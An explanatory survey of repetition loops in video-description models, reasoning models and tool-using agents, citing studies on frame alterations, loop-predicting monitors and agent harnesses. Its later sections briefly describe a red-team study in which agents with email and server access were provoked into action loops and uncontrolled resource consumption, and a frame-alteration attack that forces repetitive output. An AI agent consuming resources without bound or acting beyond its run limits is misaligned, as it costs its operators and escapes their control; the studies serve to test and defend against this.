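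Failed tests may have affected Gemini during the debugging session in the same way as repeated rejection by a user, although no user was rejecting its work. Each failed test showed that the last attempt was wrong and left another failed action in the agent's context. This explanation fits the controls in the Gemma study, but nobody appears to have rerun the session with neutral test messages or with the earlier comments removed.

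## Repeated and reordered frames in video models

Consecutive frames of a video often look almost the same, so video-description models regularly receive near-duplicate input. These models also tend to repeat themselves, but tests on ten models mostly contradict the obvious explanation that repetitive frames lead to repetitive descriptions.

### From frames to tokens

A video model first picks a limited number of frames, usually at even intervals. A vision encoder divides each frame into small patches and computes a list of numbers for each patch. A smaller network combines neighboring patches into visual tokens, which the language model reads along with the user's request. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes an open model that merges each two-by-two block of patches into one token and writes the time as text before each group of frames. *Molmo2* (Clark, Zhang and colleagues,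 2026) describes a model that uses 83 tokens per frame, or about 10,600 for 128 frames.

Some models also combine frames. Zhao, Liu and Kong (2026), in *Tokenize Moments, Not Frames*, inspected 16 open models and found that eight of them, including Qwen3-VL, encode frames in pairs. For two frames $x_a$ and $x_b$, the first step is approximately

$$U(x_a,x_b)\approx\tfrac{1}{2}W(x_a+x_b)$$

where $W$ stands for learned weights. The resulting tokens carry a blend of the two frames. To read a still image, the Qwen models duplicate it and encode the copies as a pair, so identical frames are routine input for them.

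Frames are more similar when the model samples them closer together. Zhao and colleagues found that in long videos, frames two or three seconds apart are almost as different as frames from unrelated videos. The gap between sampled frames exceeds two seconds in any video longer than about a minute if the model samples 32 frames, or longer than 16 seconds if it samples 8.

### Measuring repetitive descriptions

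Cao, Song and colleagues (2026), in *VIDEOSTF*, had ten open models describe 10,000 videos of up to three minutes, using greedy decoding. Their main measure, the repetition rate, is the share of outputs in which any five-token phrase occurs more than once:

$$RR=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathbb{1}\left[R(Y_k)>1\right]$$

Here $K$ is the number of outputs, and $R(Y_k)$ is the number of times the most frequent five-token phrase occurs in output $Y_k$. The bracketed term equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise.

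A model might write "A man in a red hat waves. The man in a red hat sits." If each word is a token and punctuation and capitals don't matter, this output has 14 tokens and ten five-token phrases. It counts as repetitive because "man in a red hat" occurs twice. If the model also wrote three descriptions without a repeated five-token phrase, its repetition rate would be 25%.

The other two measures are graded. Repetition intensity is one minus the share of distinct tokens, here $1-8/14\approx0.43$. The third measure is the entropy of the output's tokens divided by its maximum at that length, which is about 0.76 in the example. A lower ratio means more repetition.

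### Results on unaltered videos

Repetition rates ranged from 3% for LLaVA-Video to 91% for ShareGPT4Video, both with 8 frames. For most models, the rate changed little between 8 and 32 frames. But the main rate would count the example above, even though it is an ordinary description. The table shows results from a stricter measure for five models with 32 frames. LLaVA-Video appears twice because its developers trained one version on mixed data and another on video data alone.

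| Model | A phrase occurs at least twice | At least three times | At least five times | Repetitive and reached the 1,024-token limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Video | 7% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| LLaVA-Video, video data only | 58% | 27% | 8% | 7% |
| ShareGPT4Video | 82% | 47% | 11% | 17% |
| VideoLLaMA2 | 15% | 7% | 3% | 2% |
| Molmo2 | 72% | 32% | 9% | 23% |

Cao and colleagues treat the last column as severe looping. That seems too strong for Molmo2, because at least 14% of its outputs reached the limit without any five-token phrase occurring five times. Some of these may just be long descriptions, since the video captions that Clark and colleagues collected to train Molmo2 average 924 words.

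The most repetitive outputs are nevertheless poor descriptions. In a subset of 800 videos, outputs that used a phrase at least five times averaged 382 words, compared with 145 for outputs with no repeated phrase. The longer outputs still contained slightly fewer distinct content words (64.7 against 67.0). The models could still answer questions about the videos. The video-only version of LLaVA-Video scored 84.9% on multiple-choice questions about videos it had described repetitively and 84.7% on the rest.

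Greedy decoding explains little of this repetition. Sampling at temperature 0.7 lowered the video-only model's repetition rate only from 61% to 60%, whereas random sampling had almost eliminated loops in GPT-2. The share of outputs reaching the token limit rose from 12% to 20% with sampling.

### Altering the frames

Cao and colleagues altered the sampled frames in five ways. They inserted copies of one or two frames at random positions, deleted one or two frames, replaced one or two with others from the same video, reversed the sequence, or shuffled it. With 32 frames, the repetition rate averaged about 21% across the alterations for both models, up from 7% for LLaVA-Video and 11% for Qwen3-VL.

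In the comparison used to look for a cause, inserting or deleting frames raised the rate by 6 to 8 percentage points, replacing frames raised it by 5, and reversing them raised it by 3. Shuffling frames lowered it by 1 point.

Inserting or deleting frames also changes how many the model receives, so the researchers compared each edit with the same number of frames sampled evenly from the original video. LLaVA-Video's repetition rate was 18% with two inserted copies and 10% with 34 evenly spaced frames, so the copies themselves had an effect. Deleting two of 32 frames produced less repetition (10%) than sampling 30 evenly (14%), so the deletion itself did not increase repetition. In the video-only version, inserting two copies reduced the rate from 61% to 55%. Duplicate frames can therefore affect even two closely related models differently.

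The same alterations can serve as an attack. For each video that a model had described without repetition, the researchers tried up to 30 altered versions and counted a success if any of them produced a repeated five-token phrase. The highest success rate was 98%. For VideoLLaMA2, the success rate ranged from 40% to 83%, depending on the alteration.

Getting one repeated phrase is much easier than forcing a model into an endless loop. If each altered version had an independent 10% chance of producing one, at least one of 30 attempts would succeed $1-0.9^{30}\approx96\%$ of the time. Alterations can also remove repetition. Trying up to four altered versions of each video made 41% of the video-only model's repetitive outputs non-repetitive. Some of the attack's success may therefore come from giving a deterministic model many chances to produce a different output.

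### Whether redundant frames are the cause

If redundancy caused the repetition, a video made of identical frames should produce the most. Cao and colleagues tested this with 16 copies of a single frame:

| Model | One frame | 16 copies of one frame | 16 different frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Video | 9% | 0% | 7% |
| LLaVA-Video, video data only | 4% | 30% | 68% |
| ShareGPT4Video | 26% | 12% | 85% |
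| Qwen3-VL | 14% | 11% | 12% |
| Molmo2 | 15% | 27% | 63% |

In every model, the copies produced less repetition than different frames did. This is good evidence that redundancy is not the main cause, although the copies produced more repetition than a single frame in two of the five models. Similarly, removing near-duplicate frames reduced ShareGPT4Video's repetition rate only slightly.

The repeated phrases suggest another explanation. Most of them identify a person or object again, as in "woman in the green shirt". With each new frame, the model can mention someone it has already described, while 16 copies of one frame add nothing new to describe.

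Cao and colleagues conclude that altering frames raises the rate by disrupting the continuity between neighboring frames. Their best evidence comes from LLaVA-Video with 32 frames. Replacing two frames with frames from a different video raised the rate from 8% to 17%, whereas blurring, compressing or masking the same two frames, or adding noise, raised it by at most 2 percentage points. Image damage alone therefore does not explain the larger increase. But frames from a different video also give the model a new scene to describe, so this test does not isolate the effect of broken continuity.

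Their other evidence is that, across the eight variants of the alterations, the change in repetition had a correlation of 0.81 with the change in similarity between neighboring frames' tokens. For similarity across the whole video, the correlation was only 0.11. But the 0.81 correlation is positive, which means that repetition rose more where neighboring frames stayed more similar, and disruption should produce the opposite. This correlation also depends almost entirely on shuffling, which disturbed neighboring frames by far the most and did not increase repetition. Without shuffling, the correlation in the published figures is about −0.17.

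In any video longer than 16 seconds, 8 sampled frames are far enough apart that neighboring frames already have little in common, yet the alterations still more than doubled LLaVA-Video's rate. The evidence against redundancy as the cause is therefore considerably stronger than the evidence for disrupted order.

### What the models learned from captions

Cao and colleagues also audited 120,000 captions from six public training datasets. In 20,000 captions from LLaVA-Video-178K, a training dataset for LLaVA-Video, the phrase "continues to" appeared 41,688 times, or about twice per caption. When the researchers cut captions from this dataset to 300 words, 86.4% contained a repeated five-word phrase. Most of these training captions would therefore also count as repetitive under the repetition rate.

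Redundant frames may contribute indirectly to repetition. *Kangaroo* (2024), the report on another video model, describes using a language model to combine captions of individual frames. When neighboring frames had similar captions, the combined text was sometimes repetitive, and the developers had to filter it out.

Repetitive captions do not reliably produce a repetitive model, though. The two versions of LLaVA-Video learned from the same video captions, and the only difference in their training was that one also included other data. With 16 frames, that version had a rate of 5%, compared with 67% for the other. The additional data apparently kept it from adopting the captions' style. Cao and colleagues offer Molmo2 as another exception, because it is highly repetitive while PixMo-Cap, one of its training datasets, is not. But PixMo-Cap contains image captions, and the audit did not cover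 Molmo2's much longer video captions.

Caption length could also matter, since a model trained on very long captions may keep writing after it has described everything in the video. *AVoCaDO* (Chen, Ding and colleagues, 2025) tested a related idea by rewarding a captioning model for staying below a length limit. Adding this reward cut the share of outputs that collapsed into repetition from 3.9% to 0.4% on one test set and from 4.9% to 1.0% on another. Because loops make outputs long, the reward also penalized looping directly, so the result does not show that long captions caused the loops.

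### The cost of suppressing repetition

The only decoding change that clearly helped was a repetition penalty, which lowers the probability of tokens already used. It reduced ShareGPT4Video's repetition rate from 82% to 56% at a strength of 1.1 and to 27% at 1.2.

The descriptions also became less accurate. In the video-only version of LLaVA-Video, a penalty of 1.3 reduced repetition from 61% to 10%, but it also lowered a standard score for how well text matches images by 5.5%. A text-only model then answered questions using only the descriptions. It was right 64.1% of the time when the video model sampled without a penalty and 59.5% of the time with a penalty of 1.3. One description written with a penalty included groceries and a phone that were not in the video. Accurate descriptions need some repetition because the same details, such as a man's black shirt, can stay in view throughout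 a video.

### When repeating frames helps

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) repeated frames to improve answers in *When Thinking Hurts*. As a model reasons at length about a video, its attention shifts from the frames to its own text. They proposed that duplicating an important frame would keep more attention on it. In their test, the original and its copy together held more attention throughout the reasoning than the original had alone.

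To find useful frames, they measured how much duplicating frame $i$ changed the log-probability of the correct answer $a^*$ to a question $q$:

$$\Delta_i=\log P(a^*\mid\text{video with frame }i\text{ repeated},q)-\log P(a^*\mid\text{video},q)$$

They used these values to train a small network that scores frames without knowing the answer. It then selected eight of 128 frames, and the researchers inserted a copy of each next to the original. The table shows the accuracy of Qwen2.5-VL 7B, in percent:

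| Benchmark | No copies | 8 random frames | 8 lowest-scored frames | 8 highest-scored frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VideoMME | 60.9 | 61.5 | 61.3 | 63.4 |
| LongVideoBench | 51.4 | 53.0 | 52.8 | 55.1 |
| LVBench | 36.0 | 36.0 | 35.4 | 38.2 |
| MLVU | 63.0 | 61.5 | 62.3 | 66.0 |
| Video-Holmes | 35.0 | 35.0 | 35.1 | 36.0 |

The same scoring network also improved Qwen3-VL by 0.9 to 3.7 points at 128 frames. In nine of ten comparisons, repeating 16 frames gave lower accuracy than repeating eight.

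Greater attention may not be the only reason for the gains. Qwen2.5-VL encodes frames in pairs, so a copy placed next to its original will sometimes be paired with it, and the model then encodes that frame without blending it with a different one. Zhao and colleagues found that encoding every frame separately improved this model's accuracy by 2.8 points on videos with widely spaced frames, though it also doubled the number of tokens. Random copies gave weak results, so the choice of frame matters under either explanation.

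These gains are compatible with the VideoSTF results. Sun and colleagues measured the accuracy of answers, which in VideoSTF had little connection with repetitive descriptions. They also placed each copy beside its original, whereas Cao and colleagues inserted copies at random positions, where they could interrupt the sequence. Neither study measured repetition in descriptions with copies placed both ways, which would separate the effect of duplication from that of misplacement.

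Current evidence suggests that repeating a frame is one of several changes that can disrupt a video model, and that its effect depends on the model, the frame and where the copy is placed. Models given the same videos differ widely, which suggests that training is a more important cause of failure than repetition.

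## Reasoning models that repeat the same steps

Loops became less common as models grew and their instruction-tuning data improved, but they returned with reasoning models. A reasoning model writes out its working in a chain of thought, which can run to thousands of tokens. Much of this text returns to earlier steps, as the model restates the problem, checks a result, or abandons an approach and starts again. Pipis and colleagues call these cyclic actions and suggest that training on so many of them makes loops more likely. Under greedy decoding on competition mathematics, Phi-4, an ordinary instruction-tuned model, barely looped, while its reasoning counterpart looped in 43% of responses.

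Developers were still working on the problem in 2026. Liquid AI's *Reducing Doom Loops with Final Token Preference Optimization* (2026) says small reasoning models are especially prone to repeating a passage until they run out of space. *Jais 3* (2026), the report on a family of Arabic-centered models, describes an extra training stage to prevent such loops and says that one looping call can stall an agent's whole task.

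### How often reasoning models loop

Pipis and colleagues tested nine open reasoning models on the 2024 and 2025 problems of AIME, an American high-school mathematics contest. They collected 20 responses to each problem at each of six temperatures, with a limit of 30,000 tokens per response. They counted a response as looping only if it contained the same 30-gram (a run of 30 words or tokens) at least 20 times. With a looser criterion of at least ten occurrences of a 10-gram, the rate for one model, QwQ-32B, rose from 4% to 49%, but nearly all the additional cases they inspected were harmless, such as repeated use of a formula.

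The table shows the rates under greedy decoding:

| Model | Responses that looped |
|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 76% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 7B | 49% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 32B | 37% |
| R1-Distill-Llama 8B | 54% |
| OpenThinker3 1.5B | 30% |
| OpenThinker3 7B | 10% |
| QwQ-32B | 4% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 43% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 45% |

Larger models looped less than smaller ones in the same family. The OpenThinker3 models were trained by distillation, on text written by a teacher model, QwQ-32B. A student that had learned its teacher's probabilities perfectly would loop as rarely as the teacher, but the 1.5-billion-parameter student looped in 30% of responses and the teacher in 4%. Pipis and colleagues conclude that errors in learning are a key cause of loops.

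All the models except the Phi-4 reasoning models looped more on harder problems. The researchers ranked the problems by each model's accuracy at temperature 0.8, then compared greedy responses to the hardest 20 and the easiest 20. The smaller OpenThinker3 model looped on 51% of the hard problems and 13% of the easy ones. The Phi-4 models looped more on problems they could solve, because they often found the answer and then repeated a sentence about presenting it.

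### When the useful step is hard to learn

Pipis and colleagues propose two ways that errors in learning could cause loops. In one, a useful step is hard to learn and an easy alternative leads the model back to an earlier point.

Their Proposition 3.1 gives a simple case. There are $n$ equally common kinds of situation, each with its own correct action. In every situation the teacher takes the correct action with probability $1-p$, and an easy action, such as restating the problem, with probability $p$. The student cannot tell the situations apart, so it must use the same probabilities in all of them. If it gives the easy action probability $q_0$ and the correct actions $q_1,\dots,q_n$, its average training loss is

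$$\ell=-p\log q_0-\frac{1-p}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log q_i$$

Because the probabilities must sum to one, the loss is lowest when

$$q_0=p,\qquad q_i=\frac{1-p}{n}$$

With $p=0.3$ and $n=5$, the teacher takes the correct action 70% of the time. The student divides that 70% among five actions, giving each a probability of 0.14, while the easy action keeps its 0.3. Greedy decoding therefore always picks the correct action for the teacher and the easy action for the student. If the easy action leads back to the same situation, the student never leaves it. For this value of $p$, three indistinguishable actions are enough to cause this, since each then has a probability of about 0.23.

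The student's probabilities are the best possible for a learner that cannot tell the situations apart. The loop comes from always choosing the most likely action.

To see whether a real network behaves this way, the researchers trained an 85-million-parameter model to find paths through a star graph. A start node leads to a hub, and five spokes run from the hub to different endpoints. The prompt lists the connections and names the endpoint to reach. At each step, the walks in the training data moved toward that endpoint with probability 0.7 and returned to the start with probability 0.3.

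Most forward steps are easy because only one connection leads onward, but at the hub the model has to work out which spoke ends at the goal. It failed to learn this, and under greedy decoding it often moved back and forth between the start and the hub. It reached the goal in only 5.48% of cases, whereas choosing a spoke at random would succeed in 20%. When the spokes were shorter, the model learned the right choice and stopped looping.

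A smaller network could not always learn even the shorter version. On a variant of it, a 12-layer model never returned from the hub to the start under greedy decoding, while a two-layer model did so about 10 times per problem and a one-layer model about 53 times. Limited capacity can therefore cause loops by itself, which may explain some of the differences between model sizes on AIME. (These figures come from a corrected version of the paper, for which the researchers retrained the star-graph models after fixing a data-processing error.)

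The smaller OpenThinker3 model showed a similar pattern in its response to an AIME problem about sorting pairs of letters into words. It kept restating that each word was a sorted pair, and eventually did nothing else. Pipis and colleagues cut the response just before the final loop and had both this student model and its teacher continue from there 50 times at temperature 0.7. GPT-5, as the judge, found a useful insight in 34 of the teacher's continuations and one of the student's. The teacher could still make progress from the same text, so the text alone had not made the loop inevitable.

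### When the same mistake returns

Loops can also occur when no step is hard to learn. In a second star-graph experiment, each training walk followed a random spoke to its end and returned to the start if the spoke was wrong. A perfect student would give each spoke a probability of 0.2 on every visit to the hub.

The trained model was close to this, but slightly favored some spokes and tended to favor the same ones on later visits. Greedy decoding turned this small preference into a fixed choice. The model visited its most frequent spoke almost 12 times per problem on average and reached the goal in 44% of cases. At the positive temperatures tested, the average fell to about two visits and accuracy rose to about 99%.

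Pipis and colleagues argue that self-reinforcement, in which each visit to a spoke adds another example to the context, does not fully explain the repetition. The model's top choice stayed the same between consecutive visits 80% of the time, but its second choice also stayed the same 60% of the time, even though greedy decoding never selects the second choice. This argument is good but not conclusive, because the model may have selected the second-choice spoke on an earlier visit.

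A small change to the training walks removed the loops. When a walk returned to the hub, the researchers lowered by 0.1 the probability of each spoke it had already tried and added the difference to the untried ones. The model trained on these walks solved every problem under greedy decoding without repeating a spoke.

In another AIME response, the smaller OpenThinker3 model made an algebra mistake that led to a contradiction. It identified the contradiction and started again, but repeated the mistake several times. When continuing from the first contradiction at temperature 0.7, the model corrected the error in 19 of 50 attempts, while its teacher did so in all 50. This large gap suggests that the correction was also hard for the model to learn, so both mechanisms may have contributed.

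### A benchmark designed to cause loops

In *Circular Reasoning*, Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026) studied loops using problems chosen to provoke them. Their benchmark, LoopBench, has seven groups of 100 problems. Three groups require long calculations: square roots, long division and Newton's method. The other four cover Tower of Hanoi puzzles, path planning, logical paradoxes and puzzles about who is lying. The instructions require the model to write out every step.

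The researchers distinguish numerical loops, in which digits repeat for more than 500 tokens, from statement loops, in which sentences repeat. They tested open models at three temperatures, always with a mild repetition penalty. The table shows the share of LoopBench responses that looped:

| Model | Any loop, temperature 0.1 | Any loop, 0.6 | Any loop, 1.0 | Statement loop, 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
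| R1-Distill-Qwen 7B | 92% | 62% | 19% | 45% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 32B | 67% | 50% | 14% | 36% |
| R1-0528-Qwen3 8B | 23% | 15% | 4% | 6% |
| QwQ-32B | 46% | 30% | 20% | 6% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 53% | 41% | 48% | 13% |
| Qwen3 8B (base) | 42% | 22% | 20% | 2% |
| Qwen2.5 32B Instruct | 51% | 25% | 19% | 1% |

Numerical loops occurred in every type of model, while statement loops occurred mostly in reasoning models. This supports the idea that loops returned because of how reasoning models revisit earlier steps.

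Commercial models looped less. With reasoning switched on, the rate was 4.7% for Claude Opus 4.1, 5.3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 12.3% for DeepSeek-Reasoner and 23.4% for MiMo-V2-Flash. These four models are no longer their developers' latest. Most of their loops were numerical. Statement loops were more common with reasoning than without it in all six commercial systems that could run either way, although even with reasoning the rate was only 0.3% for Claude and Gemini.

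The numerical rates may include some correct answers. The 500-token threshold is based on the assumption that no problem requires more than 500 digits, but one published example requires the square root of 99,980,001 to 700 decimal places. The root is exactly 9,999, so a correct answer ends in 700 zeros, which would count as a loop if the model uses a separate token for each digit.

Other numerical loops are clear failures. Asked for the first 250 decimal places of 1/193, gpt-oss-20B worked through the division correctly and found that the digits repeat every 192 places. But when it wrote out the digits, it got stuck repeating a much shorter sequence.

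Models loop far more often on LoopBench than on ordinary tests. At temperature 0.1, R1-Distill-Qwen 7B looped on 92% of LoopBench and 17% of the 2025 AIME problems. Pipis and colleagues measured a looping rate of 49% for this model on AIME, but they used greedy decoding, no repetition penalty and a different definition of a loop.

Duan and colleagues report no significant relationship between looping and model size, which seems to contradict Pipis and colleagues. Separating the two types of loop resolves much of the conflict. As Qwen3 models grew from 8 to 32 billion parameters, statement loops fell from 10.4% to 4.3% at temperature 0.6, while numerical loops rose from 18.9% to 26.4%. In the R1-Distill-Qwen family, total looping also fell with size on LoopBench. Differences in training between families can still outweigh size, since R1-0528-Qwen3 8B looped far less than many larger models.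 That model was also trained by distillation, so distillation does not always lead to frequent loops.

### What happens inside the model

Duan and colleagues examined the internal states of R1-Distill-Qwen 14B and Qwen3 8B before and during loops. When the wording began to repeat, entropy fell suddenly to near zero. As a statement loop went on, the internal state at a given word, such as the "But" that opened a paragraph, became almost identical from one cycle to the next. A linear classifier could tell loops from normal reasoning with over 99% accuracy.

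The reasoning often became circular before the wording began to repeat. The researchers averaged the model's internal states over each sentence and grouped similar sentences into 200 clusters. Some time before a statement loop began, the responses started to cycle through the same clusters in different words. Typical sentences expressed doubt, such as "Wait, maybe I misread the problem." The clusters may partly reflect this shared style, so cycling through them does not prove that the model was repeating the same argument.

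On a puzzle about twelve people who either lie or tell the truth, Qwen3 32B found two solutions that it treated as valid. It assumed that there must be only one and concluded that it had made a mistake. It then repeated the same paragraph of doubt and re-examination.

Duan and colleagues compared 50 looping responses with 50 normal ones. Just before a statement loop, words such as "But" and "Wait" became unusually frequent and received more attention than in normal reasoning. These words tend to occur where the model is uncertain of its next word. The researchers conclude that the shift in attention triggers the loop, but they did not change the attention to see whether the loop still formed. Being stuck on a problem could produce both the words and the loop.

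They propose that attention sustains a loop once it has begun. The models attended mostly to the attention sink at the start of the text and to the most recent tokens. During a loop, the recent tokens are all repeats, and they received more attention as the loop went on. On this account, each cycle makes the next more likely. This is a plausible mechanism for self-reinforcement in long responses, but the evidence for it, too, comes from observing attention without altering it.

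### Predicting a loop before it begins

If a model's internal states change before its wording repeats, a monitor could give an early warning. Duan and colleagues built such a monitor for statement loops using CUSUM (cumulative sum), a standard method for detecting a lasting change in a series of measurements.

The linear classifier gives each sentence $i$ a score $x_i$, which is higher when the internal state resembles a loop. The monitor keeps a running total:

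$$S_i=\max\left(0,\;S_{i-1}+x_i-r\right)$$

Here $r$ is the average score in normal reasoning. The total never falls below zero, and it grows when scores stay above this average. The monitor raises an alarm once the total has exceeded a threshold for several sentences in a row, usually three to five.

Suppose that $r=0.1$, the threshold is 2, and the alarm requires three sentences with totals above the threshold. Scores of 0.3, −0.5, 0.9, 1.1, 0.8, 1.0 and 0.7 give totals of 0.2, 0, 0.8, 1.8, 2.5, 3.4 and 4.0. The last three totals are above 2, so the alarm sounds at the seventh sentence. The first score has no effect because the second sentence resets the total to zero.

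Across eight models, the monitor warned of 64% to 76% of loops before they began. On average, the warning came 37 to 51 sentences (roughly 1,300 to 1,900 tokens) before the loop. The monitor also raised false alarms on 24% to 34% of normal responses. When it didn't require several sentences in a row, it caught 72% to 86% of loops, but the false-alarm rate rose to between 40% and 62%.

These false-alarm rates are too high for many uses. The test sets contained about as many looping responses as normal ones, but loops are much rarer in ordinary work. For R1-Distill-Qwen 7B, the monitor caught 74% of loops and raised false alarms on 24% of normal responses. If 5% of responses looped, the share of alarms that were correct would be

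$$\frac{0.05\times0.74}{0.05\times0.74+0.95\times0.24}\approx14\%$$

About six in seven alarms would therefore be false. Stopping a response because of a false alarm could ruin a correct answer, whereas running a check that needs more computation would only waste that computation.

Duan and colleagues also tested inserting an instruction to conclude and give the answer when the alarm went off. For statement loops, they compared this with inserting the same kind of instruction after a sentence had repeated three times. With up to 4,000 further tokens, the later intervention let 58% to 82% of responses finish their reasoning, depending on the model. Intervening at the alarm added 2 to 8 percentage points, which is only one to four more responses out of 50 loops per model. The researchers measured whether the reasoning ended, not whether the answer was right.

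### Why temperature is only a partial remedy

Raising the temperature is the usual advice for avoiding loops, and it often works. On AIME, looping largely disappeared at higher temperatures. But the OpenThinker3 students still wrote much longer responses than their teacher, which suggests they took unnecessary steps even when they did not loop.

The star-graph experiments help explain why. When the model's errors were small, as in the test with equally likely spokes, sampling at temperature 1 fixed the problem, and the model needed about 30 tokens per walk, the same as a perfect learner. On the harder task, the training walks included some exploration of wrong spokes so that the model could recover from a bad choice. Even so, at temperature 1 it took an average of 67.4 tokens, compared with 24.6 for a perfect learner, and reached the goal 72% of the time. Random choices let the model leave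 the loop, but it still could not predict which spoke was correct.

*When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026) found that sampling left many loops when these included returns to a line of reasoning the model had already rejected. Among failed responses to the 2025 AIME problems, sampling reduced the share with such loops from 83% to 48% in the 1.5-billion-parameter R1-Distill-Qwen model and from 52% to 38% in the 7-billion-parameter one.

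Some sampling settings also prevent temperature from helping. Many programs use top-p sampling, which keeps tokens, starting with the most likely, until their combined probability reaches a threshold such as 0.9. This removes unlikely and often nonsensical tokens, but it can also remove every token that would break a loop. If the next token in the loop has a probability of 0.92, top-p keeps only that token, and its probability becomes 1.

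Chen and Wang (2026), in *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, call such a position locked. They tested eleven models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters on sentences and other short texts repeated up to 200 times. With a top-p threshold of 0.9, between 71% and 100% of the texts were locked at every position throughout the last ten repetitions, compared with none without top-p.

Some programs apply top-p before temperature, so raising the temperature cannot release a locked position, because only one token remains. Others apply temperature first, so a low temperature makes locking easier. At temperature 0.7 and a top-p threshold of 0.9, a token with an original probability of 0.823 is enough to lock the position. Chen and Wang's result may explain some of the loops that persisted on LoopBench at temperature 1, because Duan and colleagues used top-p sampling with a threshold of 0.9.

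Removing loops does not necessarily make the text good. *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)* (2026) combined a temperature of 2 with a rule that always kept at least two candidate tokens. For one sampling method, this rule cut the share of long outputs ending in a loop from 75% to 2%, but text quality remained low.

Training with sampled answers can also fail to fix greedy loops. *Athanor* (2026) describes an AI system that trains other models and inspects the results. One of its agents found that 292 answers to a set of logic puzzles hit the length limit, and 238 of them were greedy loops. It began reinforcement learning on sampled answers, but these rarely looped, so the training had little to correct. After 25 steps, as many greedy answers hit the limit as before. The agent then restarted the training with a quarter of the answers generated greedily.

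### How loops start and why they persist

The two accounts of how statement loops start are largely compatible. Duan and colleagues describe a model that cannot solve a problem but keeps trying, as would be expected when a step is hard to learn. Pipis and colleagues add a reason why the model returns to an easy step instead of attempting something new. Their explanation has better causal support, because they changed the task, the model's size and the training data and watched loops appear or disappear. But their task was small and artificial, whereas Duan and colleagues studied the internal states of full-sized reasoning models.

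According to *Jais 3*, Liquid AI also blames training that makes words such as "Wait" too likely. This explanation can be consistent with the finding that such words occur where the model is uncertain. If "Wait" has a probability of 40% and many other words share the rest, entropy is high, but greedy decoding still chooses "Wait" every time.

Numerical loops are harder to explain this way. Duan and colleagues attribute them to calculations whose digits naturally repeat, which fill the recent context with a pattern for the model to copy. The account of Pipis and colleagues would suggest that copying may also be easier than calculating the next digit, but they did not test this.

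Both papers treat why a loop persists as a separate problem from how it starts. In the AIME response with the algebra mistake, the student later fell into a second loop while listing sets of numbers. The teacher had escaped the first contradiction, but it got stuck in all five attempts when it continued greedily from the start of this second loop. The repeated text may have been enough to keep the teacher looping even though it rarely starts loops itself, but the teacher could also have found this step hard.

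A small amount of repetitive training text may be enough to make loops persist. Pipis and colleagues replaced 0.1% of the walks in the harder star-graph task with walks that only moved between the start and the hub. The probability of returning to the start then climbed toward 1 as a loop continued, which did not happen with the original data. At temperature 0.2, the average number of returns per problem rose from about 6 to 34. This is another possible answer to Xu and colleagues' question of why self-reinforcement is strong when training text rarely repeats a sentence.

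Real training data can contain such examples too. The developers of *Jais 3* checked a set of recorded searches by an AI agent and removed 305 in which the agent was stuck repeating a tool call. These made up 0.36% of the set, a larger share than in the star-graph experiment, but a tiny part of all the model's training data.

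## Agents that repeat actions that have failed

An agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a file system or a web browser. The model writes an action, such as a request to search for a file. A surrounding program, called the harness, carries out the action and adds both the action and its result, called the observation, to a transcript. The model reads this transcript before choosing its next action. When an action fails, most harnesses record it word for word, followed by the error message, so that the model can correct its mistake.

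An agent can get stuck repeating a failed action because the model keeps choosing it, much as a reasoning model can repeat a step in its chain of thought. It can also get stuck because the harness keeps calling the model and has no stopping condition. A step limit ends the run in either case, but it does not make the model choose better actions.

### Programs with no stopping rule

*When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) searched the source code of 6,549 agent projects for cycles that could call a model or tool indefinitely. An analysis program flagged 74 cases, and manual review confirmed 68 of them in 47 projects, about 0.7% of the total. The program may have missed others. Because the study analyzed code, it doesn't measure how often any of these projects loops forever.

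Unlimited retries were the most common pattern, with 17 of the 68 cases. One planning program asked a model for a plan and tried to parse the reply. If the reply was malformed, the code discarded the error and asked again, with no cap on attempts. When the model behind an assistant published by NVIDIA returned an empty reply, the program added a message demanding "a real output" and called the model again. Each round lengthened the context, so each call cost more than the last. In 65 of the 68 cases, the loop could run up an unlimited bill for model calls.

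Agent frameworks, the software libraries that developers use to build agents, already provide ways to limit the number of steps an agent takes. LangChain can cap iterations, and OpenAI's Agents SDK can cap turns. These limits work only if they cover the whole cycle. A cap on one agent's turns won't stop an outer loop from restarting that agent. Relying on the model's output to end a loop is also unreliable. In one project, the loop ended only when the model stopped asking for web searches.

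Scheduled jobs can also keep an agent running. In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to break agents that had their own email accounts and could run commands on a server. The agents used Claude Opus 4.6 or Kimi K2.5, and the failures included action loops and uncontrolled resource consumption. The agents ran in a harness called OpenClaw, which by default starts a new turn every 30 minutes to check whether anything needs attention, or 48 turns a day even if nothing does. OpenClaw also lets agents run tasks at set times. A limit on the steps in one run does not restrict how many runs a schedule starts. The study cannot be used to estimate how common such failures are, because the researchers were provoking them and the scheduled jobs often failed to start.

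Some harnesses check for repetition directly. According to *DeLoop* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2026), OpenHands, a platform for coding agents, treats an agent as stuck when it takes the same action four times in a row and gets the same result each time. A detector like this limits the waste, but it does not explain why a model would repeat an action that has just failed.

### How recording a failure can encourage it

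One explanation is that having a failed action in the transcript makes a model more likely to repeat it. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, tested this on six small models, with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters. The main test used a simulated office with twelve tools for tasks such as finding contacts and creating calendar events. Gumaan introduced typical mistakes into correct tool calls, such as leaving out a required argument, and compared how likely each model was to write the faulty call before and after the transcript recorded its failure.

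The paper calls this difference the corrective gain. For a context $C$, a failed action $a$ and an error message $o$, it is

$$G=\log P(a\mid C)-\log P(a\mid C,a,o)$$

A positive gain means the record made the failed action less likely, as the harness's designers intended. The gain was negative for all six models and for 90% to 100% of individual test cases. On average, the record multiplied the probability of each token in the failed call by about 2.8.

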